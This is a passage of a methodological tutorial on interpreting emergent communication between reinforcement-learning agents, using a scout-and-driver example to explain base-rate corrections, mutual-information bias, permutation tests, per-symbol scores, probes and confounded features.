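| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

C looked like an imprecise word for "south" in the original world and for "west" in the last one, though the scout had not changed. With equal base rates, C hardly distinguishes the two. This estimate is the best guide to the scout's own behaviour, since the scout sends C about equally often for both.

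An investigator who made every sector occur equally often has to make this correction before stating what a symbol means to a driver in the real task. Published results should include the base rates and P(m|s) so that readers can redo the calculation for their own setting. The calculation assumes that the sender keeps using symbols in the same way, but agents that continue training in the new world may well change their code.

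### What the receiver already knows

A driver seldom has only the symbol to go on. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, represent the meaning of a message as the distribution it induces over the speaker's state given the listener's own view. If x stands for that view, every term in Bayes' rule becomes conditional on it:

P(s|m,x) = P(m|s,x) × P(s|x) / Σ P(m|s′,x) × P(s′|x)

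The driver's view matters because it may rule out some states before the message arrives and because it changes the relevant base rate. Suppose the driver can see that the goal is not in the south, and the scout pays no attention to what the driver sees. Of the 150 episodes with a C, 65 remain, and 40 of those have a western goal, so P(west|C,x) is 0.62, compared with 0.27 when the investigator ignores the driver's view. Without the message, this driver would give west a probability of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, and the investigator should measure the effect of the C from that base rate.

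The second reason is that the sender may adapt its messages to the receiver's situation. For example, a scout might see which way the driver is facing and use A for "ahead", B for "to your right", C for "behind you" and D for "to your left". If every combination of heading and sector is equally likely, the scout sends B a quarter of the time for each sector, and the same holds for the other symbols. A table pooled across headings therefore shows no information about the sector. Splitting the same log by heading reveals a perfect code, in which B always means "east" when the driver faces north and "west" when the driver faces south.

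*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem on the receiver's side. One agent truthfully announces its next move, and the other picks the best reply, but the payoffs change at random from round to round. The second agent uses every announcement, yet its moves are independent of the messages when averaged over all payoffs, so a measure based on pooled counts is zero.

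Senders learn to choose symbols according to context. In Toquebiau and colleagues' game with ten everyday photographs per scene, agents succeeded 96.5% of the time when the sender chose a symbol that fitted the target better than the other pictures, but only 9.7% of the time, about chance, when the sender considered the target alone.

Splitting the log by context makes every table smaller, so it is worth doing only for views that could plausibly matter. Investigators who can query the sender's network directly don't have to wait for rare combinations to turn up in a log. Andreas and colleagues sampled pairs of speaker and listener views from the task, and for each listener view drew alternative speaker views that were compatible with it. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior from an agent's probability of sending the message in each case.

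### Intervals and zero counts

The estimate of 0.90 for P(north|A) comes from 400 uses of A, and another 1,000 episodes would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval measures this uncertainty. If we recorded many logs and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is 0.87 to 0.93 for P(north|A). If A had been used only 40 times, 36 of them for northern goals, the estimate would still be 0.90, but the interval would be 0.77 to 0.96. For P(west|C), estimated from 40 of 150 uses, the interval is 0.20 to 0.34.

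The scout never sent A for a western goal, but this zero needs care because only 100 goals were in the west. If an event has not happened in n independent tries, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So the scout might send A for up to 3% of western goals. That hardly matters in this world, but in the world where 40% of goals lie in the west, it would mean that about 8% of As accompany a western goal.

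Zeros also break formulas that contain logarithms. The "west" entry in Skyrms's vector for A is −∞, even though the sample can't show that west is impossible when A is sent. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number to every count before dividing. Adding 1 to each of A's four counts makes P(west|A) equal to 1/404, or 0.0025, and the vector entry becomes about −5.3. Adding 0.5 makes it about −6.3. Because the entry then depends mainly on an arbitrary constant, it is more honest to report the upper limit on the probability as well.

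Smoothing affects rare symbols more. If a symbol occurred four times, always with a northern goal, the raw estimate of P(north|m) would be 1. Adding 1 to the count for each of the four sectors gives 5/8, or 0.63. Dividing the four added counts in proportion to the base rates makes more sense, and gives (4 + 1.6)/8, or 0.70. A symbol with no data would then keep the base rates, whereas with equal additions it would seem to lower the probability of north from 0.40 to 0.25.

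### Many steps, few episodes

These intervals assume independent observations. A scout that sends a symbol at each of 20 steps produces 1,000 rows in 50 episodes. If the goal doesn't move and the scout repeats the same symbol within each episode, the rows contain 50 independent observations, each copied 20 times.

Partial repetition is more common. Statisticians account for it by dividing the number of rows by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of rows per episode and ρ is the correlation between rows from the same episode. With k = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 rows provide about as much information as 95 independent ones.

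The simplest solution is to keep one step per episode, either a fixed step or one picked at random. To use every step, the investigator can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes. She draws 50 episodes from the 50 recorded, with repeats allowed, recalculates the table, and does this a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimates vary between logs.

Counting steps also changes the base rates when episodes differ in length. If 10% of goals are in the west and take four times as long to reach as the others, they account for 31% of the steps. That figure may be right for someone who intercepts a message at a random moment, but it is wrong for a driver at the start of an episode.

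The same reasoning applies to training runs. Wu and Xiao treat each run as one observation, however many episodes it includes. They give no p-values for 90 combinations of agents from different runs because those combinations reuse the same agents.

### Information from pure chance

Mutual information between symbol and state is a natural summary of the whole table, and the next section discusses it alongside other scores. The direct estimate of mutual information, which statisticians call the plug-in estimate, treats the observed proportions as the true probabilities, and it is usually too high in small samples.

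If a scout sends symbols at random, the true mutual information is zero, but in any finite log some symbols will accompany some sectors slightly more often than others. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains that these chance associations never cancel out because the measure cannot go below zero. *Information-theoretic analysis of realistic odor plumes* gives another explanation: each conditional distribution is based on fewer samples than the overall one, so the estimate of the remaining uncertainty is further off. In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) warn that averaging over many data sets reduces random error but not this bias, so averaging 25 short logs gives a steadier estimate that is just as inflated.

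Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, worked out the size of the error for recordings of neurons, where the same problem arises with stimuli and responses. If every cell of the table is possible, the main term, which they credit to a 1955 paper by Miller, is

bias ≈ (rows − 1) × (columns − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where N is the number of independent samples. For a 4-by-4 table the numerator is 9. With 50 episodes, pure chance contributes 0.13 bits on average. With 1,000 it contributes 0.0065 bits. The table of 1,000 episodes gives an estimate of 0.845 bits, so subtracting the bias barely changes it. But an investigator who has recorded 50 episodes of 20 near-identical steps and enters N = 1,000 will subtract 0.0065 where 0.13 was needed.

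In *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, Bâ (2026) derives the same formula (in natural units, without the ln 2) and checks it in simulations with 10 to 1,000 samples. In one case, a model of drivers' ages and insurance claims, the true mutual information is 0.0097, but the bias with 100 samples is 0.03, about three times as large. Bâ recommends the correction for samples of up to 200 and finds that it makes little difference for samples of 500 or more.

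The standard correction can go wrong for exactly the codes that investigators hope to find. Panzeri and Treves give a more general version for tables in which some cells are impossible. It replaces the product in the numerator with

(number of possible cells) − (number of symbols in use) − (number of states − 1)

When all 16 cells are possible, this is 16 − 4 − 3 = 9, as before. A perfect one-to-one code has only four possible cells, which gives 4 − 4 − 3 = −3, so the estimate from 50 episodes is on average about 0.04 bits too low. The usual correction would subtract another 0.13 bits. Nobody knows for certain which cells are possible. Counting all 16 tends to overstate the bias and counting only the occupied ones tends to understate it, so the two calculations give a range. For the scout's table, which has one empty cell, the range is 0.0058 to 0.0065 bits.

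The investigator can also correct the estimate without the formula. This involves estimating the information from the full log and from random subsets, plotting the estimates against 1/N, and fitting a line that extends to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data. If the points don't lie close to a line, the log is too short for this correction.

Splitting the data by context increases the bias. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) notes that plug-in estimates of conditional mutual information, which average the information within each context, are also usually too high. Each context has its own table built from a fraction of the data, so the total bias is the bias for a single table multiplied by the number of contexts. With four headings, the scout's bias would rise from 0.0065 bits to 0.026 bits.

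The number of samples affects how we should read a small threshold. To show that a message depended on the sender's state and not on a second variable, which took six values in training, Wu and Xiao required the message to carry less than 0.01 bits about that variable once the state was known. If all seven tokens were possible in every case, an estimate from 10,000 independent samples would be about 0.0065 bits by chance alone. That is more than half the threshold, so the test is strict. With 1,000 episodes, the same threshold could fail a sender that ignored the variable completely.

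### The permutation test

To find out whether a table could be the product of chance, the investigator can break the link between symbols and states and see what remains. The method is to leave the states in place, shuffle the symbols among the episodes, and recalculate the mutual information. Shuffling preserves how often each symbol and each state occurs. After, say, 999 shuffles, the p-value is

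p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one) / 1,000

The smallest possible value is 0.001. If the log has many steps per episode, the investigator must keep each sequence of symbols whole when shuffling between episodes. Otherwise the shuffled data will lack the repetition of the real data, and the test will underestimate how strong an association chance can produce. To test a context-dependent code, the investigator shuffles only among episodes with the same context.

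*Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* applies a strict shuffle test to brain recordings. The researchers shuffled the data 100 times and accepted a cell as informative only if its real value exceeded the highest shuffled value anywhere in the time window. Using the highest value corrects for testing many moments. An investigator who tests one symbol set against twenty features needs the same correction, since at the usual 5% level about one useless feature in twenty would pass by chance. The investigator should take the highest score across all the features from each shuffle and require the real scores to beat those.

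Significance can also be tested without shuffling. For independent samples from a sender that ignores the state, 2N times the estimated mutual information (in nats) approximately follows a chi-square distribution. In a 4-by-4 table, the estimate has to exceed about 0.24 bits with 50 episodes, or 0.012 bits with 1,000, to be significant at the 5% level. Bâ shows that subtracting the bias from the estimate doesn't change the result if the same amount is subtracted from the threshold. With 50 episodes spread over 16 cells, the approximation is rough, so shuffling is safer.

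The scout's 0.845 bits easily passes the significance test. If the log had several thousand episodes, a nearly useless sender with 0.02 bits would usually pass too. A low p-value rules out chance as the explanation, but it doesn't show that a symbol picks out a sector.

Some researchers also subtract the average shuffled value as an estimate of the bias. This works well when the true information is low, but *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* reports that it gives slight underestimates when the information is high. Panzeri and Treves explain that this happens because shuffling puts counts into cells that the real code never uses, which gives the shuffled tables more bias than the real one.

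No correction can make the estimate of how much messages reveal about the state reliable when a log contains nearly as many different messages as episodes. Five symbols in a row, each chosen from four, allow 1,024 messages, so in 1,000 episodes most of the messages that occur may do so only once or twice. A message that occurs once seems to identify its state with certainty. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), which deals with the same problem in counting patterns of activity inside neural networks, recommends reporting the number of distinct categories divided by the number of samples, and the share of categories that contain a single sample. As the first figure approaches 1, the estimate rises towards the full uncertainty about the state, 1.85 bits in the scout's world, even if the sender has learned nothing. The investigator then has to record more episodes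 or count smaller units, such as the symbol in each position, though counting smaller units may miss meanings that only combinations carry.

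## Scores for how much a symbol says about the state

Tables of counts are hard to compare, so researchers condense them into scores. The example values below come from the scout with 1,000 episodes. Its symbols C and D are synonyms, and its goals lie north, east, south and west with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

### Scores for a single symbol

Lift is the posterior divided by the base rate:

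lift(s, m) = P(s|m) / P(s)

A lift of 1 means that the symbol leaves the probability of the state unchanged. After an A, a northern goal has a lift of 0.90/0.40, or 2.25. Each entry in Skyrms's vector is the logarithm of a lift, which information theorists call pointwise mutual information. Dividing P(m|s) by P(m) gives the same number, so lift avoids the confusion between rows and columns.

Lift can make a symbol look like a name for a rare state when it only weakly predicts that state. East after a B and west after a C both have a lift of 2.67, but the goal is in the east 80% of the time after a B and in the west only 27% of the time after a C. The highest possible lift is 1/P(s), which is 10 for west and only 2.5 for north. A symbol sent only once, when the goal was in the west, would have a lift of 10. Lift should therefore be reported with the posterior and the number of times the symbol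 was sent.

To describe a symbol's effect on all the sectors at once, the investigator can average its log lifts, weighted by the posteriors:

D(m) = Σ P(s|m) log₂(P(s|m) / P(s))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the symbol shifts the probabilities from the base rates. An alternative score, H(S) − H(S|m), is the uncertainty before the symbol minus the uncertainty after it. Both are in bits, and people call both "the information in a symbol", but they can rank symbols in opposite orders.

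| Symbol | Most likely sector | Lift | Shift from base rates | Drop in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | north (0.90) | 2.25 | 0.83 bits | 1.30 bits |
| B | east (0.80) | 2.67 | 0.82 bits | 0.81 bits |
| C or D | south (0.57) | 2.83 | 0.90 bits | 0.28 bits |

C has the largest shift because it moves probability towards two rare sectors, but it only lowers the driver's uncertainty from 1.85 to 1.57 bits. The drop can also be negative. When the goal lay to the left in 90% of episodes, the half-trained sender's B raised the uncertainty from 0.47 to 0.99 bits, a drop of −0.52, while the shift was 0.55. Anyone who reports information per symbol therefore has to state whether they used the shift or the drop.

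### Mutual information

Both versions average to the mutual information when each symbol is weighted by how often it occurs. For the scout, this is 0.845 bits. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same identity for the actions of two agents instead of a symbol and the state.

Messages cannot remove more uncertainty than there is, so the scout's messages can carry at most H(S), or 1.846 bits, about the state. The scout's 0.845 bits is 46% of that. The number of symbols sets another limit, here log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the lower of the two limits applies. Wu and Xiao compare one of their thresholds with the capacity of seven tokens, 2.81 bits. But their agents' private state had only three values, so a perfect code for it would carry at most 1.58 bits and would seem to leave nearly half the channel unused.

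Mutual information is high whenever messages and states depend on each other, even if no symbol picks out a single state. Suppose another scout sends A when the goal is in the north or west and B when it is in the east or south. Its messages carry 1 bit, more than the first scout's, although neither symbol identifies a sector.

Many researchers divide mutual information by an entropy to get a score between 0 and 1, but they choose different entropies. Dividing by H(S) gives 0.458 for the scout. Peters and colleagues list a version that divides by the average of the state and message entropies, which gives 0.455. The difference grows if the investigator merges C and D into one symbol. The mutual information stays at 0.845 bits and the first score stays at 0.458, but the second rises to 0.495. The survey by Peters and colleagues also describes two scores, "consistency" and "effectiveness",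 as better when lower, although its formulas give 1 to a perfect code and 0 to random messages.

Chauhan and Bera divide by the smaller of the two entropies, and their results show that this ratio can be misleading. The normalised score was 0.232 for the goal's sector and 0.218 for whether the vehicle already pointed the right way. Yet knowing the symbol improved guesses about the sector by 17.6 percentage points and guesses about alignment by only 0.3. A yes-or-no feature has at most 1 bit of entropy, and much less if one answer is far more common, so a small amount of information can be a large share of it. Chauhan and Bera warn that the normalised scores are not comparable across features and base their claims on the improvement in guessing.

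### Best guesses and purity

Best-guess accuracy is the share of episodes in which someone who saw only the symbol, and always named the most likely sector, would be right:

accuracy = Σ P(m) × max P(s|m)

For the scout this is (360 + 240 + 85 + 85)/1,000, or 0.77. Always guessing north would give 0.40, so the symbols add 0.37 and remove 62% of the errors. Chauhan and Bera call this kind of gain "lift", which is unrelated to the ratio defined above.

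The scout with only two symbols has an accuracy of 0.70, since guessing north after A and east after B is right for those two sectors and wrong for the others. It scores lower than the first scout on accuracy but higher on mutual information. Both rankings are valid, because accuracy depends only on the top guess and doesn't count the information in a symbol that rules out two sectors but leaves the other two open. If the same state remains the best guess after every symbol, the gain in accuracy is zero, however much the probabilities change.

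Purity comes from research on clustering. If we group episodes by symbol, purity is the share of episodes that belong to the most common sector in their group, which is again 0.77. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, applied it to the game with pairs of photographs. They grouped 463 kinds of object by the symbol the sender used most often for each, then checked how well the groups matched 20 broad categories such as weapons and mammals. This version leaves out any variation in the symbols used for the same kind of object. A symbol that the sender used for 40% of the cat pictures counts as the symbol for cats if no other symbol was more common.

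Purity rises with the number of groups, and a sender with a separate symbol for every object would reach 100% whatever the categories were. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore always compared purity with the result of assigning symbols to objects at random. In one variant, sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds of object. A sender using 43 symbols reached a purity of 45%, compared with about 24% for random assignment, and a sender using two symbols reached 23%, compared with about 16%.

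Two symbols can't match 20 categories well, even if they mark a real distinction. Lazaridou and colleagues inspected the two-symbol codes and thought the symbols roughly separated living from non-living things. But above-chance purity is weak evidence for this, because objects in the same category also tend to look alike, and the test with noise images suggested that agents in this game rely on appearance.

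### One symbol for each feature

Context independence measures how close a code comes to having one symbol for each feature and one feature for each symbol. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, defined it in two steps. For each feature f, find the symbol m_f that makes the feature most probable. Then multiply the two conditional probabilities and average over the features:

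CI = (1 / number of features) × Σ P(m_f|f) × P(f|m_f)

For the scout, the features are the four sectors:

| Sector | Symbol chosen | P(symbol given sector) | P(sector given symbol) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.810 |
| East | B | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.640 |
| South | C (or D) | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.241 |
| West | C (or D) | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.107 |

The average is 0.449. Merging C and D doubles the probability of the chosen symbol for south and west, which raises the score to 0.536 although the driver learns nothing more. This is what Lowe and colleagues mean when they say context independence penalises synonyms. The formula also counts C twice, for south and for west, and only the low products show that the two sectors share a symbol.

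Every sector gets the same weight, however rare it is, so West accounts for a quarter of the score even though it occurs in only a tenth of the episodes. A sender that chose among the four symbols at random would score about 1/16, and the score would be lower with more symbols or features. Bogin and colleagues therefore advise comparing scores only between settings that have the same number of symbols and the same number of features.

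They devised the measure for longer messages, in which a speaker used several symbols to tell a listener which coloured blocks to collect and how many. To work out which symbol went with which feature, they first used IBM Model 1, a statistical method from machine translation that aligns the words of two languages. In one code, which scored 0.74, the symbol 7 always accompanied yellow and nothing else. Symbol 8 always meant blue, but the usual message for three blue blocks used 9 instead.

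A code can identify every task unambiguously and still score low on context independence. For comparison, Bogin and colleagues scripted a speaker that used a fixed, unique but random string for each task. With eight colours and three numbers, the listener learned to complete nearly all the tasks. The speaker's context independence was only between 0.09 and 0.17, because the code had a name for each whole task but none for individual colours or numbers. Context independence therefore tests whether individual symbols have stable meanings, and a low value does not show that whole messages lack them.

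### Scores that leave the state out

Speaker consistency sounds like a measure of steady meaning, but it relates messages to the sender's own actions:

SC = Σ P(a,m) log₂(P(a,m) / (P(a) × P(m)))

Here a is the action the sender takes after sending m. Lowe and colleagues use this version, which is the mutual information between m and a. The original, in *Social Influence*, averages how well the symbol predicts the action and how well the action predicts the symbol. That score is supposed to run from 0 to 1, but the printed formula adds up terms for every symbol, action and agent, so users have to take averages instead to stay on that scale. In one of the games in *Social Influence*, agents clean a river and collect apples. A sender that always used the same symbol while cleaning would score well.

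Suppose the scout tosses a coin after each message to choose which of two landing pads to return to. Its speaker consistency is 0, though its symbols still carry 0.845 bits about the goal. A scout that used its symbols to announce the landing pad would have a speaker consistency of 1 bit and reveal nothing about the goal. The score is relevant to reference only if the list of candidate features includes the sender's next action. Even then, it doesn't show that anyone uses the message, and a later section describes an experiment in which the score was misleading.

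Message entropy, H(M), measures how varied the messages are. Some researchers take low entropy as a sign of a consistent code. The relation between entropy and mutual information shows why that is unsafe:

I(S;M) = H(M) − H(M|S)

The last term is the uncertainty about the message when the state is known.

| Sender | H(M) | H(M given S) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
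| Sends a random symbol | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| The scout | 1.87 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| One symbol for each sector | 1.85 | 0 | 1.85 |

A sender that always uses the same symbol has the lowest possible entropy on both measures, and its symbol refers to nothing. Chauhan and Bera's agents did this for roughly the first 2 million of their 15 million training steps, when the channel had a perplexity of 1.00. Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy in bits, so a value of 1 means that only one symbol was in use. High entropy isn't good evidence of reference either, since random messages have the most. H(M) only establishes an upper limit on how much information the messages can carry about the state.

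### Checking scores against the size of the alphabet

That limit lets readers check published figures without the original data. Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, placed two agents in a 5-by-5 grid, where both had to be at a treasure at the same time. Each could send one of four symbols at every step. The agents either learned their own code or used a fixed one, in which a rule chose the symbol from the direction of the treasure relative to the sender. After 500 training episodes, they needed 28.7 steps on average with the learned code and 43.2 with the fixed one. Zhang concludes that the learned code is closer to how the agents process information internally.

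The scores reported for the learned code are inconsistent. Four symbols allow at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of entropy, yet Zhang reports that the entropy of the symbol distribution settled at 2.6 bits. Zhang also reports that two of the symbols made up 77% of use, which limits the entropy to 1.78 bits, reached when those two have 38.5% each and the other two have 11.5% each. For the fixed code, Zhang reports an entropy of 1.8 bits but a share of about 25% for each symbol, which implies close to 2 bits. An entropy of 1.8 bits needs clearly unequal shares, such as 45%, 25%, 15% and 15%.

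A figure of 2.6 bits would be possible if it described pairs of symbols, one from each agent, but the paper does not describe it that way. The frequencies imply that the learned code had the lower entropy of the two, whereas the paper says it had the higher and treats this as a sign of a more complex code. Knowing which code had the higher entropy would not show what the symbols stood for.

Zhang also compares how often the two agents used each symbol, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average divergence of each agent's frequencies from the midpoint between them, and it is 0 when the frequencies are identical. The reported 0.08 shows that the two agents used each symbol at similar rates, but Zhang takes it as evidence of a shared convention. If both agents send A half the time and B half the time, the divergence is 0 even if one sends A for north and the other sends A for south.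 A test for a shared convention would have to compare the agents' posteriors for each symbol.

Only one of the analyses connects symbols to the situation. In it, a classifier guessed the sender's "situational context" from the symbol with 58% accuracy, which Zhang compares with 25% for chance and 100% for the fixed code. The 25% is correct only if there were four equally common contexts in the learned-code episodes. If so, the classifier could have reached at most 73% accuracy, because the symbols were used unequally. Each of the two common symbols could give correct guesses for only one context, or 25% of episodes, and the two rare symbols together appeared in only 23%. Compared with that maximum, 58% is a fairly strong association for a code that Zhang describes as opaque.

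The agents may have had little useful information to exchange. Both could see the treasure, and no cell is more than eight moves from a starting corner, so each could have walked to the treasure and waited there without any message. The step counts suggest that neither pair had learned the task well, and the difference between the counts is not evidence that a learned symbol referred to anything.

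### Probes for messages that are hard to count

Counting requires messages that recur. Some agents send continuous vectors, lists of numbers that may never repeat exactly. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that such a vector is equivalent to another layer in one large network and gives each agent access to the other's internal state. Long strings of symbols may not recur either. In both cases, the investigator can train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a feature from the message.

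The investigator pairs each message with the true value of the feature, trains the probe on some episodes, and tests it on others. Each episode should be used entirely for training or entirely for testing, because otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising near-copies of messages it has already seen. For a single discrete symbol, the best possible probe is a lookup table, and no probe could be expected to beat 0.77 on the scout's messages.

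The accuracy means little without a baseline, usually the accuracy of always guessing the most common class (40% for the scout). Accuracy on shuffled labels is also a useful baseline because it exposes leaks between the training and test episodes.

A probe that outputs probabilities can also give a lower limit on mutual information. The investigator takes −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the true state, averages over the test episodes, and subtracts the result from H(S). If the average were 1.2 bits in the scout's world, the messages would carry at least about 0.65 bits. A probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the message may lack the feature or the probe may be too simple to find it.

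A powerful probe has the opposite problem of finding information that the receiver may not use. Suppose each message is a pair of numbers, and the goal is on the left when both have the same sign and on the right when the signs differ. A linear probe, which can only weigh and add the two numbers, does no better than chance if all four combinations of signs are equally common. A small neural network can learn the rule and be right every time. But if the receiver has never learned to compare the signs, this information in the message doesn't affect its behaviour. In the extreme case where a sender passes on its whole camera image, a powerful probe could find almost any visible feature in the message.

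It helps to report both a linear probe and a stronger one, and to train each twice on everything else the receiver can see, once with the message and once without it. Lowe and colleagues did this for agents playing simple games with varying payoffs. Their probes predicted an opponent's next action about as well without its message as with it, because the payoffs already provided most of the information needed. Probing the receiver's internal layers gives evidence closer to its behaviour, but only changing the message can establish whether the receiver depends on it.

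### Which scores to report

Peters (2025), in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, complains that the field has no common metrics, which makes results hard to compare. Researchers often respond by reporting several. *CtD* (2026), for example, combines mutual information adjusted for chance with context independence and other scores. Reporting more scores doesn't help much if each one is an average over the code.

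For discrete symbols, a useful report starts with one row per symbol, listing its count, the posterior for each state with an interval, and the lifts. It then gives mutual information alongside H(S) and an estimate of the bias from limited data, and best-guess accuracy alongside the majority-class rate. Together, mutual information and best-guess accuracy show which codes narrow down the state without identifying it. Context independence is worth adding when the claim is that each feature has its own symbol, preferably calculated both with and without merging synonyms. Entropy is a useful check on the other figures.

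The rows are necessary because the averages can be high even when one symbol is useless. Suppose a scout has five symbols, A to E. It sends E in a random fifth of episodes and identifies the sector perfectly with A to D in the rest. The mutual information is 1.48 bits (80% of the maximum), best-guess accuracy is 0.88, and context independence is 0.80. All three scores are high, but E carries no information about the sector, since the posteriors after E equal the base rates and every lift is 1. An investigator who inferred from the averages that all five symbols referred to sectors would be wrong about a fifth of the messages.

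Average scores can also be low even when one symbol always indicates the same thing. If a scout sends B for half of the western goals and A for everything else, B always means that the goal is in the west. But the mutual information is only 0.19 bits, a tenth of the maximum, and accuracy rises only from 0.40 to 0.45.

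## Telling which feature of the world a symbol tracks

A symbol that correlates with one feature of the world also correlates with everything that goes along with that feature, and the scores described so far don't show which of these features the sender responds to. For example, if the driver always starts facing north, no table of counts can show whether the scout's A means "east" or "right".

In many tasks such features agree usually rather than always, which gives the investigator something to work with. Suppose goals lie only in the east or the west, equally often, and the driver starts facing north in 96% of episodes and south in the rest. When it faces south, an eastern goal requires a left turn. The scout can see both the goal and the driver, and 1,000 episodes give these counts:

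| Goal | Required turn | Episodes | A sent | B sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | right | 480 | 432 | 48 |
| East | left | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| West | left | 480 | 48 | 432 |
| West | right | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The scout sends A for 90% of right turns and 10% of left turns, wherever the goal is. An A raises the probability of a right turn from 0.50 to 0.90, and the probability of an eastern goal from 0.50 to 0.87. The symbols carry 0.53 bits about the turn and 0.44 bits about the sector, so someone who considered only sectors would report that A was a fairly good word for "east". But in the 40 episodes where the driver faces south, where a right turn leads west, the symbol fits the turn 36 times and the sector only 4 times.

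### What one feature adds to another

Conditional mutual information measures how much a message reveals about one feature to someone who already knows another. For the sector S and the turn T, it is

I(M;S|T) = H(M|T) − H(M|S,T)

Knowing the turn leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the scout's symbol. Learning the sector as well doesn't change that figure, so I(M;S|T) is zero. Knowing only the sector leaves 0.563 bits of uncertainty about the symbol, and learning the turn as well lowers this to 0.469, so I(M;T|S) is 0.094 bits. The sector already predicts the turn so well that only 0.24 bits of uncertainty about the turn remain, so the 0.094 bits should be judged against a maximum of 0.24 bits rather than 1 bit.

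If both conditional figures were well above zero, the symbol would depend on both features, or on a third feature related to both. If both were near zero even though the symbol carried plenty of information about each feature alone, the log would contain too few episodes in which the features disagree. Similar plain scores could come from a symbol that encodes both features or from one that encodes a single feature that predicts the other, so they can't by themselves establish the mixture of sector and steering direction that Chauhan and Bera describe.

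Ranking features by plain mutual information also favours the most detailed one. The exact compass bearing of the goal can never score lower than its sector, because the bearing determines the sector. The investigator has to check whether the bearing predicts the symbol any better than the sector does. If it doesn't, the sector is the better description of what the symbol tracks.

Some published scores assume that the features are independent. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) uses one called positional disentanglement. For each position in a message, it finds the two features with the highest mutual information and divides the difference between their values by the higher one. The scout's symbol scores (0.53 − 0.44)/0.53, or 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, although it depends on the turn alone. If the investigator replaced the turn in the list with an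 irrelevant feature such as the driver's battery level, the score would rise to 1, with the sector as the top feature.

### Breaking the tie

Only 4% of the scout's episodes separate the two features, so a log of 100 episodes would contain about four useful ones. It is more efficient for the investigator to create such episodes by making the driver face south in half of the test episodes. The scout's symbols then carry no information about the sector but still carry 0.53 bits about the turn. The investigator then has to correct for the changed base rates.

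The result is harder to interpret if the driver never faced south during training. The scout had no reason to distinguish "east" from "right", so its reaction to a south-facing driver shows only how its network extends the code to unfamiliar states. On Shea and colleagues' account of functional content, the rewards supported both readings equally. The investigator can report what the symbol tracks in the new episodes, but not that it tracked the same thing during training.

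A more precise version of the test compares the sender's probabilities for each symbol between two states that differ in one respect. This may be difficult because changing one feature can change another. Moving the goal from east to west, for example, also changes the required turn unless the driver turns around too. The investigator therefore needs some pairs in which the sector changes but the turn doesn't, and others in which the turn changes but the sector doesn't.

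Checking what the sender can see also helps, because a sender can track a hidden feature only through a visible one. In the grid experiments by Kajić and colleagues, the sender saw only the goal's location, and the receiver always started in the centre. Each location had its own shortest routes, so a message could refer to either a place or a route. Moving the receiver's starting point would not have shown which, because the sender couldn't see the receiver.

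Varying the number of available messages gives some evidence, however. Performance stopped improving at about four messages in one layout and eight or nine in others, roughly the number needed to tell the shortest paths apart. With nine messages available, most messages covered goals along a single shortest path. With more, senders increasingly gave each location its own message. So whether a symbol was best described as tracking a path or a location depended on how many messages were available, although the task stayed the same.

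The list of features should also include the sender's identity. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman et al., 2025), two agents in separate rooms took turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw whether the state was red or green, and the receiver opened or closed a switch without seeing the state. After 10,000 episodes, the pairs earned the maximum reward. In about 40% of 1,000 runs, both agents used the signals in the same way. In another 40%, they used them in opposite ways. One sent X for red, the other sent X for green, and each had learned to respond to its partner's usage.

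Pooling both agents' messages in one log would make the symbol X look meaningless. When a third agent joined pairs that had trained alone, average reward recovered only to 0.80 out of 1. Groups of three that trained together from the start almost always agreed on the signals, because each agent had to respond to two partners with a single set of habits, which forced those partners to use the signals in the same way.

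### An oracle with a map and a navigator with a camera

In *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of messages that two agents exchanged in realistic simulated buildings. One agent, the navigator, had to find coloured cylinders in a set order. It had a camera that also measured depth, and knew the colour of its next goal. The other agent, the oracle, had a map of the walls, the cylinders and the navigator's position and heading, but didn't know which cylinder came next. At every step the two exchanged two rounds of messages. The navigator then moved forward 25 centimetres, turned by 30 degrees or declared that it had found the goal.

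For the pair to work well, one agent had to send the colour and the other the location. On tasks with three goals, a navigator without an oracle found 26% of them. Pairs found 63% when their messages were two unrestricted numbers, and 70% when each message divided a total weight of 1 between two "words". A single agent with both the map and the camera also found 70%. Pairs given random messages did about as well as a navigator alone.

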